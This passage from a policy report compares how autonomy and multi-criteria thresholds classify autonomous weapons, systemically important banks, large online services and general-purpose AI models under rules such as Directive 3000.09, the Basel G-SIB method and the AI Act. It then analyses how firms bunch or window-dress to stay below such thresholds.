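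Much of the uncertainty about where the line falls comes from the phrase "specific target groups". The directive's examples of such groups include a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a Just Security example, a commander sends a swarm of drones after such a formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance aircraft spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search the area and attack tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, it isn't clear whether the commander or the drones selected the targets. A broader permitted group lets the weapon do more of the selection while still counting as semi-autonomous.

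It is also unclear how much a weapon's class depends on how a unit uses it. The word "can" suggests that the class depends on the design, but Just Security reads the definition as requiring the weapon to be both able and authorised to select targets. The difference matters for Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. In practice, an operator makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The Altius would therefore be an autonomous weapon if the class depends on design, but semi-autonomous on Just Security's reading, under which an order could make it autonomous without any change to the machine.

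A weapon that crosses the line must go through a special review unless the military waives it. Human Rights Watch (2023) has urged the Pentagon to make these reviews transparent and limit the waivers. The policy that the U.S. Department of Defense announced in 2023 also requires weapons on both sides of the line to be designed so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

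That requirement is a standard, and it is looser than it may sound. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously, without manual control or human approval of each attack. The standard is deliberately vague. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances in which a weapon operates.

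The directive has other gaps. According to Human Rights Watch, it doesn't apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. The 2012 version also excluded mines, unarmed vehicles and systems for operations in cyberspace, so it wouldn't have covered an agent that chose and attacked computer networks without supervision.

In *Defining Autonomy*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, considers software the definition's most important omission. It points out that people apply the definition to the drone or missile, although the software that directs many drones may soon choose the targets. It proposes that the definition cover any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one".

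This is a sensible correction, since splitting selection and attack between two programs doesn't make an attack less autonomous. But CSIS also describes the new scope as including any military agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. That is much wider than its own definition, because an agent that schedules fuel deliveries can contribute to an attack without selecting anything.

Legislative text from a House committee would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The guidelines could cover a system with very little autonomy, because coverage depends on the system's influence over the person who decides, much as it does under the DHS oversight requirement.

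### A definition under revision

The definitions above come from the 2023 version of the directive and may change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid revision if the new text shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon has to notify Congress of any change within 30 days and explain it.

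Military doctrine has been changing too. The Pentagon revised its targeting guidance in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The guidance describes future systems in which AI starts an action while people monitor it. A Pentagon official said in response that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

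Congress may turn part of the standard into rules. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and list requirements for these systems. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), these include operator supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. An engineer can check most of these before anyone uses the weapon, whereas the phrase alone leaves people to argue about compliance afterwards.

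The same bill would flatly prohibit the use of these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The possible harm is so great that the drafters left no room for judgment. The ban covers only that decision, but a separate bill from Senator Gillibrand would prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets. The House committee's version of the defence bill has less detail on autonomous weapons. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text.

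### Why these lines stay within one domain

All three sets of rules draw a line on autonomy, but each applies to one kind of activity.

| Rule | What the line depends on | What it leaves out | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK self-driving test | Whether the vehicle can travel autonomously, and do so safely and legally | Features that only assist a driver | The design, for particular places and conditions |
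| DHS ban | Whether AI is the sole basis for a decision | Earlier steps, such as choosing whom to investigate | The single decision |
| Directive 3000.09 | Whether the weapon selects its own targets | How general or capable the weapon is, and software that only recommends targets | The design, though some readers also consider how the military uses the weapon |

When a rule covers only one domain, the other dimensions of agency stay roughly constant. All cars can injure people on a road, and driving is the only thing they do. Two cars with similar equipment differ mainly in whether a person or the system drives, so the level of autonomy is a fair guide to which duties make sense. The same level would be a much weaker guide in a law that covered cars, chess programs and spam filters together.

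To see how much this can help, suppose that only 40 of the 100 imaginary systems control anything important, such as money or machinery, and that these 40 include all 25 dangerous ones.

| Autonomy level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that control something important | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Dangerous systems | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

If the law applies only to these 40 systems and its duties start at level 3, it misses four dangerous systems and burdens three harmless ones. Those seven errors compare with at least 20 for any cut-off that applies to all 100 systems. If a miss counts four times as much as an unnecessary burden, the best cut-off for the 40 systems moves to level 2, and the lowest possible weighted error total is 12, compared with 40 for a law covering all 100. A domain-specific law is in effect a conditional veto, because the legislature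 settles the question of efficacy when it chooses the domain.

### General-purpose agents

Unlike a car, a general-purpose agent can move between domains. The office assistant (3,3,3,3) might pay an invoice, sort job applications and book a hospital appointment in one morning. Its developer can't know which of these tasks a customer will ask for, so a legal threshold based on the design would have to use one autonomy level for all of them, which would bring back the 20 errors.

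A legal line works better when it applies to the deployment, because the firm that installs the assistant knows which accounts it can reach and who approves its actions. The firm can also set a different level of autonomy for each task. For example, it could let the assistant send meeting invitations without approval but require approval for payments. A law on payments could then apply only to that part of the assistant's work. This approach depends on the firm knowing what the assistant will do. If the instructions are as vague as "sort out my inbox", the assistant may enter a regulated domain that nobody planned for.

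A law that draws its line at each decision applies wherever the agent is used, but an agent can make far more decisions than people can review. If the assistant took 10,000 actions a day and a person spent one minute on each, the firm would need about 21 full-time reviewers. A workable law would have to list the decisions that need a person, as DHS does with arrests and benefit denials. The list would then set the rule's scope, as the domain does for cars, and harmful decisions that aren't on it would go unreviewed until somebody added them.

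Military planners already face a version of this problem with "agentic warfare", a term Scale AI uses for agents that analyse data, plan operations and carry out some of the steps alongside human staff. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such agents fall under Directive 3000.09, whose categories assume that the autonomous system is a weapon.

Legal thresholds based on autonomy also miss systems that are dangerous for other reasons. The research adviser (1,1,5,5) never acts alone, so neither the self-driving test nor the definition of an autonomous weapon would cover it, even if it advised on driving or warfare. But an officer who denied a benefit solely because of its answer would break the DHS rule. None of these rules would cover a reader who followed its instructions for making a pathogen more contagious, because the danger would come from the adviser's capability and a person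 would have made every decision.

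## Designating systems by several criteria

A threshold on autonomy misses some dangerous systems. A law can catch more of them by using several criteria and letting an authority make a *designation*, a formal decision that a named firm or product is subject to stricter duties. Bank regulators have done this for more than a decade, and they publish enough data for outsiders to repeat most of the calculation.

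### How regulators score banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, looks every year for banks whose failure could damage the world economy. Its method, set out in *Global systemically important banks*, measures how much harm a bank's failure would cause, not how likely the failure is. A cautious bank and a reckless one therefore get the same score if they do the same amount of the same business.

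The score combines 13 indicators in five categories, each with a weight of 20%.

| Category | Why it matters | Indicators and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Other banks can't quickly replace a large bank | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | The damage spreads further and is harder to coordinate | Claims abroad (10%), liabilities abroad (10%) |
| Interconnectedness | Trouble at one firm spreads through its contracts with others | Assets and liabilities with other financial firms (6.67% each), securities outstanding (6.67%) |
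| Substitutability | Customers may struggle to get the same service elsewhere | Assets held in custody for clients (6.67%), payments (6.67%), underwriting (3.33%), trading volume (3.33%) |
| Complexity | A complicated bank takes more time and money to wind up | Privately traded derivatives (6.67%), assets without a clear market price (6.67%), securities held for trading or sale (6.67%) |

The score for each indicator is the bank's share of the total for a sample of banks, multiplied by 10,000:

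indicator score = 10,000 × (bank's amount ÷ sample's total).

A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures therefore scores 300 *basis points* for size. The sample consists of the 75 largest banks, plus any others that were designated the year before or that national supervisors add. The Committee averages the indicators within each category, using the weights above, and then averages the five category scores.

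A bank that scores at least 130 must hold extra capital, which can absorb losses before the bank fails. The requirement rises with the score in steps called buckets. The table combines the thresholds in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* with the 2026 list of banks in Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks in 2026 |
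|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

Regulators want the top bucket to stay empty. Its higher requirement is there to discourage JPMorgan Chase from growing into it.

### One invented bank

A hypothetical bank of moderate size holds a large share of the world's securities in custody. The sample totals below are the actual figures for the end of 2024, in billions of euros.

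| Indicator | Invented bank | Sample total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | 1,700 | 112,282 | 151.4 |
| Claims abroad | 400 | 26,525 | 150.8 |
| Liabilities abroad | 300 | 21,778 | 137.8 |
| Assets with other financial firms | 150 | 11,305 | 132.7 |
| Liabilities to other financial firms | 160 | 11,117 | 143.9 |
| Securities outstanding | 250 | 20,204 | 123.7 |
| Assets in custody | 30,000 | 227,864 | 1,316.6 |
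| Payments | 200,000 | 3,448,906 | 579.9 |
| Underwriting | 100 | 9,105 | 109.8 |
| Trading volume | 1% of each type | – | 100.0 |
| Privately traded derivatives | 5,000 | 715,872 | 69.8 |
| Assets without a clear market price | 5 | 756 | 66.1 |
| Securities held for trading or sale | 40 | 4,445 | 90.0 |

The category scores are 151.4 for size, 144.3 for cross-border activity, 133.4 for interconnectedness, 667.1 for substitutability and 75.3 for complexity. Their average is 234, which would put the bank in bucket 2.

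However, the Committee caps the substitutability score at 500. In 2013 it found that this category had more influence than it had intended on banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody. This is the gap between weight and influence that Paruolo and colleagues describe. With the cap, the invented bank's score is

(151.4 + 144.3 + 133.4 + 500 + 75.3) ÷ 5 ≈ 201,

so it falls to bucket 1 and its extra capital requirement drops from 1.5% to 1.0%.

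Unlike a veto, a cap stops one extreme dimension from deciding the class. It also removes the incentive to become less extreme. The invented bank could cut its custody business from €30,000 billion to about €18,600 billion without lowering its score. A bank that processed every payment in the sample and did nothing else would score only 100, so the formula wouldn't designate it, even though its failure would stop all those payments. The Committee has said it wants to find another way to handle this category so that it can remove the cap.

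Until then, the method lets supervisors correct such a result by adding a bank that scores below 130. The Committee expects them to do this only in exceptional cases, with documented evidence that outsiders can verify. To guard against favouritism, a supervisor needs a stronger justification to seek a lower requirement for a bank from its own country than to seek a higher one. For a bank from another country, the higher requirement needs the stronger justification.

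### When every bank grows at once

Each indicator is a share of the sample's total, so no bank's score would change if every bank doubled in size. The cut-off has been 130 since 2012. Total exposures in the sample rose from €66,313 billion at the end of 2013 to €112,282 billion at the end of 2024, partly because of inflation and changes in the sample. Over that period, the size score of a bank whose exposures stayed at €1,000 billion would have fallen from 151 to 89.

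Relative scores make sense for deciding which banks should hold more capital, since separate rules set a minimum for every bank. They would work badly for agents that all become more autonomous together. Suppose ten firms each have an agent that can work unsupervised for one hour, so each agent has a tenth of the total and scores 1,000. If a year later all ten agents can work unsupervised for ten hours, each still scores 1,000 and none of the firms has new duties.

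Shares also require a ratio scale, such as an amount in euros, and the levels of an agency profile don't form one. In a sample of two agents at A.4 and A.2, the first has 4 ÷ 6 = 67% of the total autonomy. If the levels were numbered from 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5, its share would be 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5%. A rule that applied the Basel formula to AI agents would therefore have to use quantities such as hours of unsupervised work or the value of the payments an agent can make.

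A fixed threshold has the opposite problem, because it covers more systems as the technology advances. This is appropriate if the threshold marks a dangerous level of ability, since an agent doesn't become safer when its competitors improve. But if the threshold is meant to single out the few most advanced systems, someone has to keep raising it.

### Designation without a formula

The US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of financial regulators, relied more on judgment when it designated the insurer MetLife. Under a federal statute, FSOC had to decide whether "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the country's financial stability, considering factors listed in the statute. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Risk Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, one of FSOC's reasons was that MetLife's complexity would make it hard to wind up, which would prolong the uncertainty.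 FSOC had also designated American International Group, Prudential Financial and General Electric.

MetLife sued in January 2015, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the designation. She accepted that MetLife was the kind of company FSOC could designate but called the process "fatally flawed", according to Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC's "Too-Big-to-Fail" Designation* (2016). Three of her criticisms would also matter to an AI regulator.

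The first was inconsistency. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that FSOC had abandoned two definitions from its own guidance while insisting that nothing had changed. One definition concerned whether FSOC would consider MetLife's vulnerability to financial distress. The Basel Committee avoids this dispute by stating in advance that only the impact of a failure counts. An AI regulator would similarly have to decide whether to assess how much damage an agent could do or how likely that damage was.

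The judge also found that FSOC had never projected the losses that MetLife's distress would cause. In a passage that the law firm Paul, Weiss quotes, she wrote that a "summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". An agency profile isn't a prediction either, so a regulator could better defend designating the power-grid controller (5,5,1,1) if it described how a wrong command could spread through the network and how many homes would lose power, rather than just citing the two fives.

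The third criticism was that FSOC had ignored what designation would cost MetLife. FSOC replied that, under the statute, only the threat to financial stability mattered. That position has some logic, because the cost of a duty doesn't affect how dangerous a firm is. But cost does matter when regulators decide which duties to impose, so a law could avoid the dispute by separating that decision from the designation.

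### Designation by a single number

At the other extreme, under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, a platform or search engine qualifies for stricter duties once it has 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported that the European Commission used this threshold to designate ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on 31 August 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026), OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million users for ChatGPT search. Roblox estimated that it had 46.6 million, 3.6% above the threshold.

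Even when a threshold is a single number, somebody has to decide what kind of service it applies to. ChatGPT can search the web, but it also writes essays and code without searching. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, as quoted in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026).

The user count fits duties that concern effects on the public. Designated services must, for instance, assess risks to elections, minors and mental health, and pay for a yearly outside audit. But the count would be a poor guide to the danger from an agent's own actions. The grid controller has one customer, the network operator, but could black out a region, while a chatbot with 50 million users might only suggest recipes.

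The Commission can revoke a designation if a service stays below 45 million users for a whole year, so a service whose user count varies around the threshold doesn't gain and lose duties every month. A rule based on agency would need a similar provision, since a firm can change an agent's autonomy in an afternoon.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The AI Act combines a number with a list of criteria. Its stricter rules for general-purpose AI models apply to models with "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Article 51* gives two ways for a model to enter that class:

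- The model has "high impact capabilities", judged by suitable tests and methods. The law presumes this if the developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it.
- The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII. It can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the first condition or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. With the notification, the developer can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. The model stays in the class unless the developer convinces the Commission.

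A developer might argue, for example, that an inefficient training run produced a model weaker than many models below the threshold. Low autonomy would be a less convincing reason, because even if a model is released as a chatbot with no tools, a customer can later connect it to email and a bank account without changing its training compute.

Autonomy matters more for the second route. Besides compute, the criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the size or quality of the training data, and the types of input and output. Point (e) covers the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use, and other points cover its reach. The European Commission has said that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation.

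The annex gives no weights, cut-offs or order of priority. Suppose a developer trains a highly autonomous model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the number that triggers the presumption. The Commission could designate it, but the developer can't calculate whether it will. "Can be decisive" might mean that extreme autonomy is enough by itself, or only that it can settle the matter when other criteria also support designation. One advantage of having no weights is that the Commission needn't let a small number of parameters offset an extreme level of autonomy.

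As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't seem to have announced any designation based on criteria other than compute. Its powers to enforce these rules took effect only on 2 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the first formal requests for information followed later that month. Those requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations, monitoring and copyright. The scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, first met in person on 23 November.

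The criteria may also be hard to apply. In 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre published six outside reports on assessing general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). One proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities, and another examines reach as a criterion. The reports inform the Commission's work but don't provide the missing weights for the criteria.

The compute threshold is fixed at 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission explains that it should capture the most advanced models at any given time, so the models in the class may change. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, it will cover more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but sets no date for a review. The compute threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text as amended in July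 2026.

### When a system must meet every criterion

Under Article 51, either route is enough. California's SB 53 instead applies many of its duties only to developers that exceed both 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. A developer that falls short on one criterion is exempt from those duties, however far it exceeds the other. This cumulative test works like taking the minimum of several scores, whereas Article 51 works more like taking the maximum.

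Invented figures for the three imaginary systems show how the tests differ. In this example, the underlying models of the assistant and the adviser are general-purpose, and the controller's isn't.

| System | Training operations | Monthly EU users | Developer's revenue | Above the EU user threshold? | Presumed systemic risk in the EU? | SB 53 duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-grid controller | 10²² | 1 company | $50 million | No | No | None |
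| Office assistant | 2 × 10²⁵ | 60 million | $2 billion | Yes | Yes | None |
| Research adviser | 3 × 10²⁶ | 200,000 | $300 million | No | Yes | Some |

(The assistant would also have to count as a platform or search engine for the Digital Services Act's stricter duties to apply.)

None of these tests covers the controller, even though it has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the three. Annex XIII doesn't apply, because the Commission can use it only for general-purpose models. The controller might still be high-risk under the AI Act, but because of its use in critical infrastructure rather than its level of agency.

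Revenue is a sensible criterion for deciding which firms can afford an expensive duty, but it is a poor indicator of danger, since a small firm can sell a very capable model. A legislature worried about the burden on small firms could give them simpler duties or more time to comply without treating their agents as safer.

### What an agency rule could borrow

The most useful feature of these schemes is a presumption that a developer can rebut, because it lets lawmakers set a lower threshold without burdening every harmless system above it. In the earlier example of 100 systems, where a missed dangerous system counted four times as much as an unnecessary burden, the best cut-off without rebuttal was autonomy level 3, with a weighted error total of 40. Suppose developers can rebut the presumption for half of the harmless systems above the cut-off and for none of the dangerous ones. The total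 then falls to 28 with a cut-off at level 3 and to 27 with one at level 2, which makes the lower threshold slightly better.

That calculation ignores the cost of hearing the arguments and assumes the regulator is never fooled. If the regulator also mistakenly exempted two of the dangerous systems, the total at level 2 would rise to 35. A rebuttal should therefore depend on evidence the regulator can check, such as technical limits on an agent's access, rather than on a developer's account of how customers will behave.

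An agency rule would also need a way to designate dangerous systems that fall below the threshold, because developers have no reason to report them. Annex XIII and the Basel supervisors' power to add banks both serve this purpose. Any such power should extend to specialised systems like the controller, which Annex XIII leaves out.

Caps require more caution. A cap makes sense when an indicator can rise without increasing the danger, as when an agent has 60 tools that only read documents. Capping efficacy would be a mistake, because a single system can do the most damage at the highest level of efficacy.

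Regulators should publish their reasons in enough detail for others to test them. The Basel Committee discloses the sample totals, cut-offs and indicators so that a bank can see how its own decisions affect its score. The AI Act requires a public list of models with systemic risk, subject to protection for trade secrets, but other developers couldn't learn from a list of names how much weight the regulator gave to autonomy. If the regulator also published an explanation of each designation, they could get a sense of this even without numerical weights. It would also be easier to see whether the regulator treated similar models alike.

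Reviews need to be much more frequent for AI agents than for banks. The Basel Committee reviews its method every three years, and changes take even longer to take effect. Its 2018 revision added trading volume and changed the substitutability weights, but Mondaq (2018) reported that the resulting capital requirements were not due to apply until January 2023. A regulator of agents could review its thresholds every year and reassess an agent whenever the developer gives it substantially more autonomy or access.

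### Delay, litigation and discretion

The ordinary banking timetable is also slow. Gandel (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* that BNP Paribas moved up a bucket in November 2026 and must meet the higher capital requirement from January 2028. OpenAI released Astra within about a month of first warning that the model might be at the Critical level. A designation that took a year would often apply to a model that its developer had already replaced.

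A presumption reduces this delay because the first duties can apply before the regulator has weighed every criterion. The two-week notification rule in the AI Act helps for the same reason. Designations under Annex XIII have no such shortcut, so the models whose autonomy is most likely to matter go through the slowest procedure. Temporary duties, such as keeping logs and limiting access to critical systems, could reduce the danger while the Commission decides.

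Litigation also takes time. Going by the dates in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, the MetLife case lasted more than 14 months and ended with a US trial court rescinding the designation. That single US decision doesn't predict how European judges would treat Annex XIII. But when criteria are unweighted, a developer can always claim that the regulator gave one factor too much importance. A formula leaves less to dispute in each case, although firms may then contest the weights.

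Discretion is the hardest of these problems to remove, because the same power that lets regulators catch an unusual danger also lets them spare a favoured company. The Basel rule that makes it harder to justify leniency towards a country's own banks would be worth copying for AI, since governments may want to protect their national developers. The AI Act's scientific panel is a partial safeguard, because its alerts can prompt a designation. But the panel can't designate a model itself, and the Act doesn't specify how autonomous a model has to be before the Commission must act.

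## How firms respond to thresholds

Once a law sets a threshold, firms can plan around it. Some will keep their agents just below it, which produces *bunching*, an excess of cases just on the side with lighter rules. The same bunching can appear whether firms have made their agents safer or have only changed a label, so a regulator needs to know what the firms did.

### Who moves below the line

Economists use the term *notch* for a point where the total burden jumps. Suppose a law imposes duties costing £100,000 a year on any agent that can make a payment of more than £10,000 without approval. Suppose also that each extra £1,000 on the agent's spending limit is worth £25,000 a year to the firm that uses the agent, up to the largest payment the firm needs to make.

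A firm that needs a limit of £12,000 would gain £50,000 from the last £2,000 but pay £100,000 to meet the extra duties, so it does better with a limit of £10,000. A firm that needs £16,000 would gain £150,000 from the last £6,000, so it keeps its limit and accepts the duties. The gain equals the cost of the duties at £14,000, so any limit above £10,000 but below £14,000 leaves a firm worse off than a limit of exactly £10,000. If every firm knew the law and could adjust freely, none would set a limit in this "losing range".

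Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, use this pattern to measure responses to a threshold. A notch produces more cases on the lighter side, and fewer on the heavier side, than there would be without the law. To estimate these differences, a researcher fits a smooth curve to the cases well away from the threshold and uses it to predict the distribution without the law. In the invented counts below, the curve is a straight line.

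| Spending limit | Agents expected without the law | Agents observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| £7,001–8,000 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| £8,001–9,000 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| £9,001–10,000 | 100 | 280 | +180 |
| £10,001–11,000 | 90 | 20 | −70 |
| £11,001–12,000 | 80 | 25 | −55 |
| £12,001–13,000 | 70 | 30 | −40 |
| £13,001–14,000 | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| £14,001–15,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| £15,001–16,000 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

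The excess below the line is 180 agents, which matches the 180 missing above it. The curve predicts 300 agents in the losing range, and 120 of them (40%) are still there, perhaps because their firms haven't heard of the law or because a contract fixes the limit. If nothing had held those firms back, the excess would have been 180 ÷ 0.6 = 300 agents.

Kleven and Waseem applied the method to income tax records from Pakistan, where tax bills jumped at certain incomes. They found large, sharp bunching, even though most taxpayers in the losing ranges didn't respond and taxpayers' underlying sensitivity to tax was modest. The bunching was large because a notch creates such a strong incentive. In the example above, raising the limit from £10,000 to £10,001 brings a firm £25 and costs it £100,000.

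Firms would probably respond more readily to a threshold for AI agents than those taxpayers did, because an agent's permissions are easier to change than a person's earnings.

The estimate depends on the curve being right. Many firms would choose £10,000 anyway because it is a round number, so some of the excess may have nothing to do with the law. A researcher could check for similar peaks at £5,000 and £20,000, or look at the limits firms set before the law existed. Some of the missing agents may also have left the market. If 30 firms had withdrawn their agents, the excess would be only 150.

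### A real cut, a new label or two smaller agents

The counts don't show how the firms got below the line. A firm whose agent used to make £15,000 payments has several options:

- **Reduce the activity.** The firm lowers the limit to £10,000 and a person handles anything larger.
- **Change the label.** The firm adds a clerk who clicks "approve" on every payment without reading it, then reports that the agent spends nothing without approval.
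- **Split the activity.** The firm uses two agents that each pay half of the bill.

Waseem (2013) used administrative records for 2006 to 2010 and found a similar mixture in how taxpayers in Pakistan responded to another reform. Some reduced their earnings, while others moved income into a different tax category, changed the legal form of their business or moved in or out of the formal economy.

Researchers can separate real changes from changes in reporting by looking for a threshold where a real change would gain a firm very little. Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* describes such a threshold, created by a minimum tax on Pakistani companies. Many companies still bunched there, which suggests that they were adjusting what they reported rather than what they did. An AI regulator could apply the same reasoning to a law that strongly rewarded firms for adding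 an approval step but gave them no reason to care whether the approver read anything. A sudden rise in approval steps would then be weak evidence of better supervision.

### French firms and the fiftieth employee

Lawmakers don't always want firms to reduce what a threshold measures, even when the reduction is real. Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016) used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these laws cost. They fitted an economic model to the data and used it to calculate how large firms would have been without the rules. They found that the cost was equivalent to a 2.3% variable tax on labour.

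For a firm that pays 50 people €40,000 each, a 2.3% tax on the whole wage bill comes to €46,000 a year. Hiring the fiftieth person would then cost more than twice that person's pay.

In an earlier version based on data for 2002 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost the economy less than 1% of GDP if wages could adjust freely, but more than 5% if wages couldn't fall. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained. The cost estimate depends heavily on the assumption about wages, as well as on the number of firms near the threshold.

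We also can't tell from a firm's size whether its managers turned away a fiftieth employee, hired a contractor instead or opened a second company. But even if every firm with 49 employees had really stayed small, that would be a drawback of the threshold, because labour law is meant to protect workers, not to keep firms small.

An agent law may be different, because its purpose can be to limit what agents do without supervision. If all 180 firms in the invented example really lowered their limits, the bunching would partly be an intended effect of the law. If firms are spread evenly within each row of the table, each agent could then spend about £1,500 less per payment on average. Together, the firms would give up benefits worth about £6.75 million a year. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the larger payments caused, and on whether the duties these firms escaped would have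 prevented more of that harm than the lower limits did.

### Banks at the end of the year

The world's largest banks offer better evidence on what firms do near a threshold. Their extra capital requirements depend on a score that regulators have calculated from year-end figures. A bank can therefore lower its score by *window-dressing*, which means shrinking for a few days around the reporting date.

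Suppose a bank scores 231, just inside the second bucket, and has €600 billion of risk-weighted assets and €30,000 billion of privately traded derivatives. The derivatives figure is the notional amount, which is used to calculate payments and is far larger than the money at stake. Based on the sample total for the end of 2024, cutting the derivatives by about €2,200 billion, or 7%, would reduce the score to 229. The bank would drop to the first bucket, and its capital requirement would fall by 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, or €3 billion.

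Banks trade less around the new year anyway, so a fall in December doesn't prove that they are trying to lower their scores. To account for this, *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) compares banks close to a bucket threshold with banks further away, before and after the scoring system took effect in 2016. Both groups trade less in December, but the banks near a threshold gain more from a small cut in their scores. The study uses quarterly data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022.

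To illustrate this *difference-in-differences* method with invented numbers, suppose the year-end cut grows from 4% to 10% among banks near a threshold and from 4% to 5% among the others. The estimated effect of the scoring system is (10 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 5 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the cuts in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the system.

Naylor and colleagues found that the system caused about half of the year-end fall in privately traded derivatives. That half was about €30 trillion, or around 5% of global activity. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, gives a range of 3% to 5%. The effect is surprisingly large given that derivatives make up only 6.67% of the score. The results for repos (short-term loans secured on assets such as bonds) were in the same direction but less robust.

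Banks may choose derivatives partly because they are easy to adjust. *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study for the European Central Bank, found larger year-end reductions among banks with more to gain and among those whose balance sheets were easier to change. Any compensatory score has this weakness, because a firm can reduce its score by lowering whichever indicator is easiest to lower, even if most of the danger comes from what another indicator measures.

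A small reduction in a score can determine whether a firm is covered. Naylor and colleagues cite research that compared EU banks' year-end scores from 2014 to 2020 with scores estimated from neighbouring quarters. Up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements because their scores dipped at year-end, and three of them avoided designation altogether. These figures include ordinary seasonal changes, so they are not a count of banks that deliberately avoided the rules.

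The European Banking Federation (EBF, 2026) objects that the research treats every year-end change as window-dressing and ignores seasonal trading and year-end costs. That isn't quite right, because Naylor and colleagues attribute only about half of the fall to the scoring system, and their comparison removes any seasonal change that affects both groups of banks equally. The comparison would fail only if seasonal trading had changed differently after 2016 for banks near a threshold.

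The federation also argues that most derivatives are long-term contracts, so banks can't window-dress them. But a bank can postpone new contracts until January or cancel pairs of existing contracts that offset each other. Three other industry bodies, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, likewise told the Basel Committee that its proposal lacked robust evidence. All four represent firms with an interest in the outcome.

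The Basel Committee called window-dressing "unacceptable" in 2018. In March 2024, it proposed calculating scores from averages over the reporting year instead of year-end values (Basel Committee, 2024). The Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against window-dressing in October, along with a consultation on its scoring method.

The case for averages holds whether or not banks shrink deliberately to lower their scores. Torstensson and Welz (2023) point out in *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework* that seasonal changes also distort a measurement taken on one date. A bank that is unusually small every December for innocent reasons would still get a score that is too low for the rest of the year.

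### Thresholds for AI

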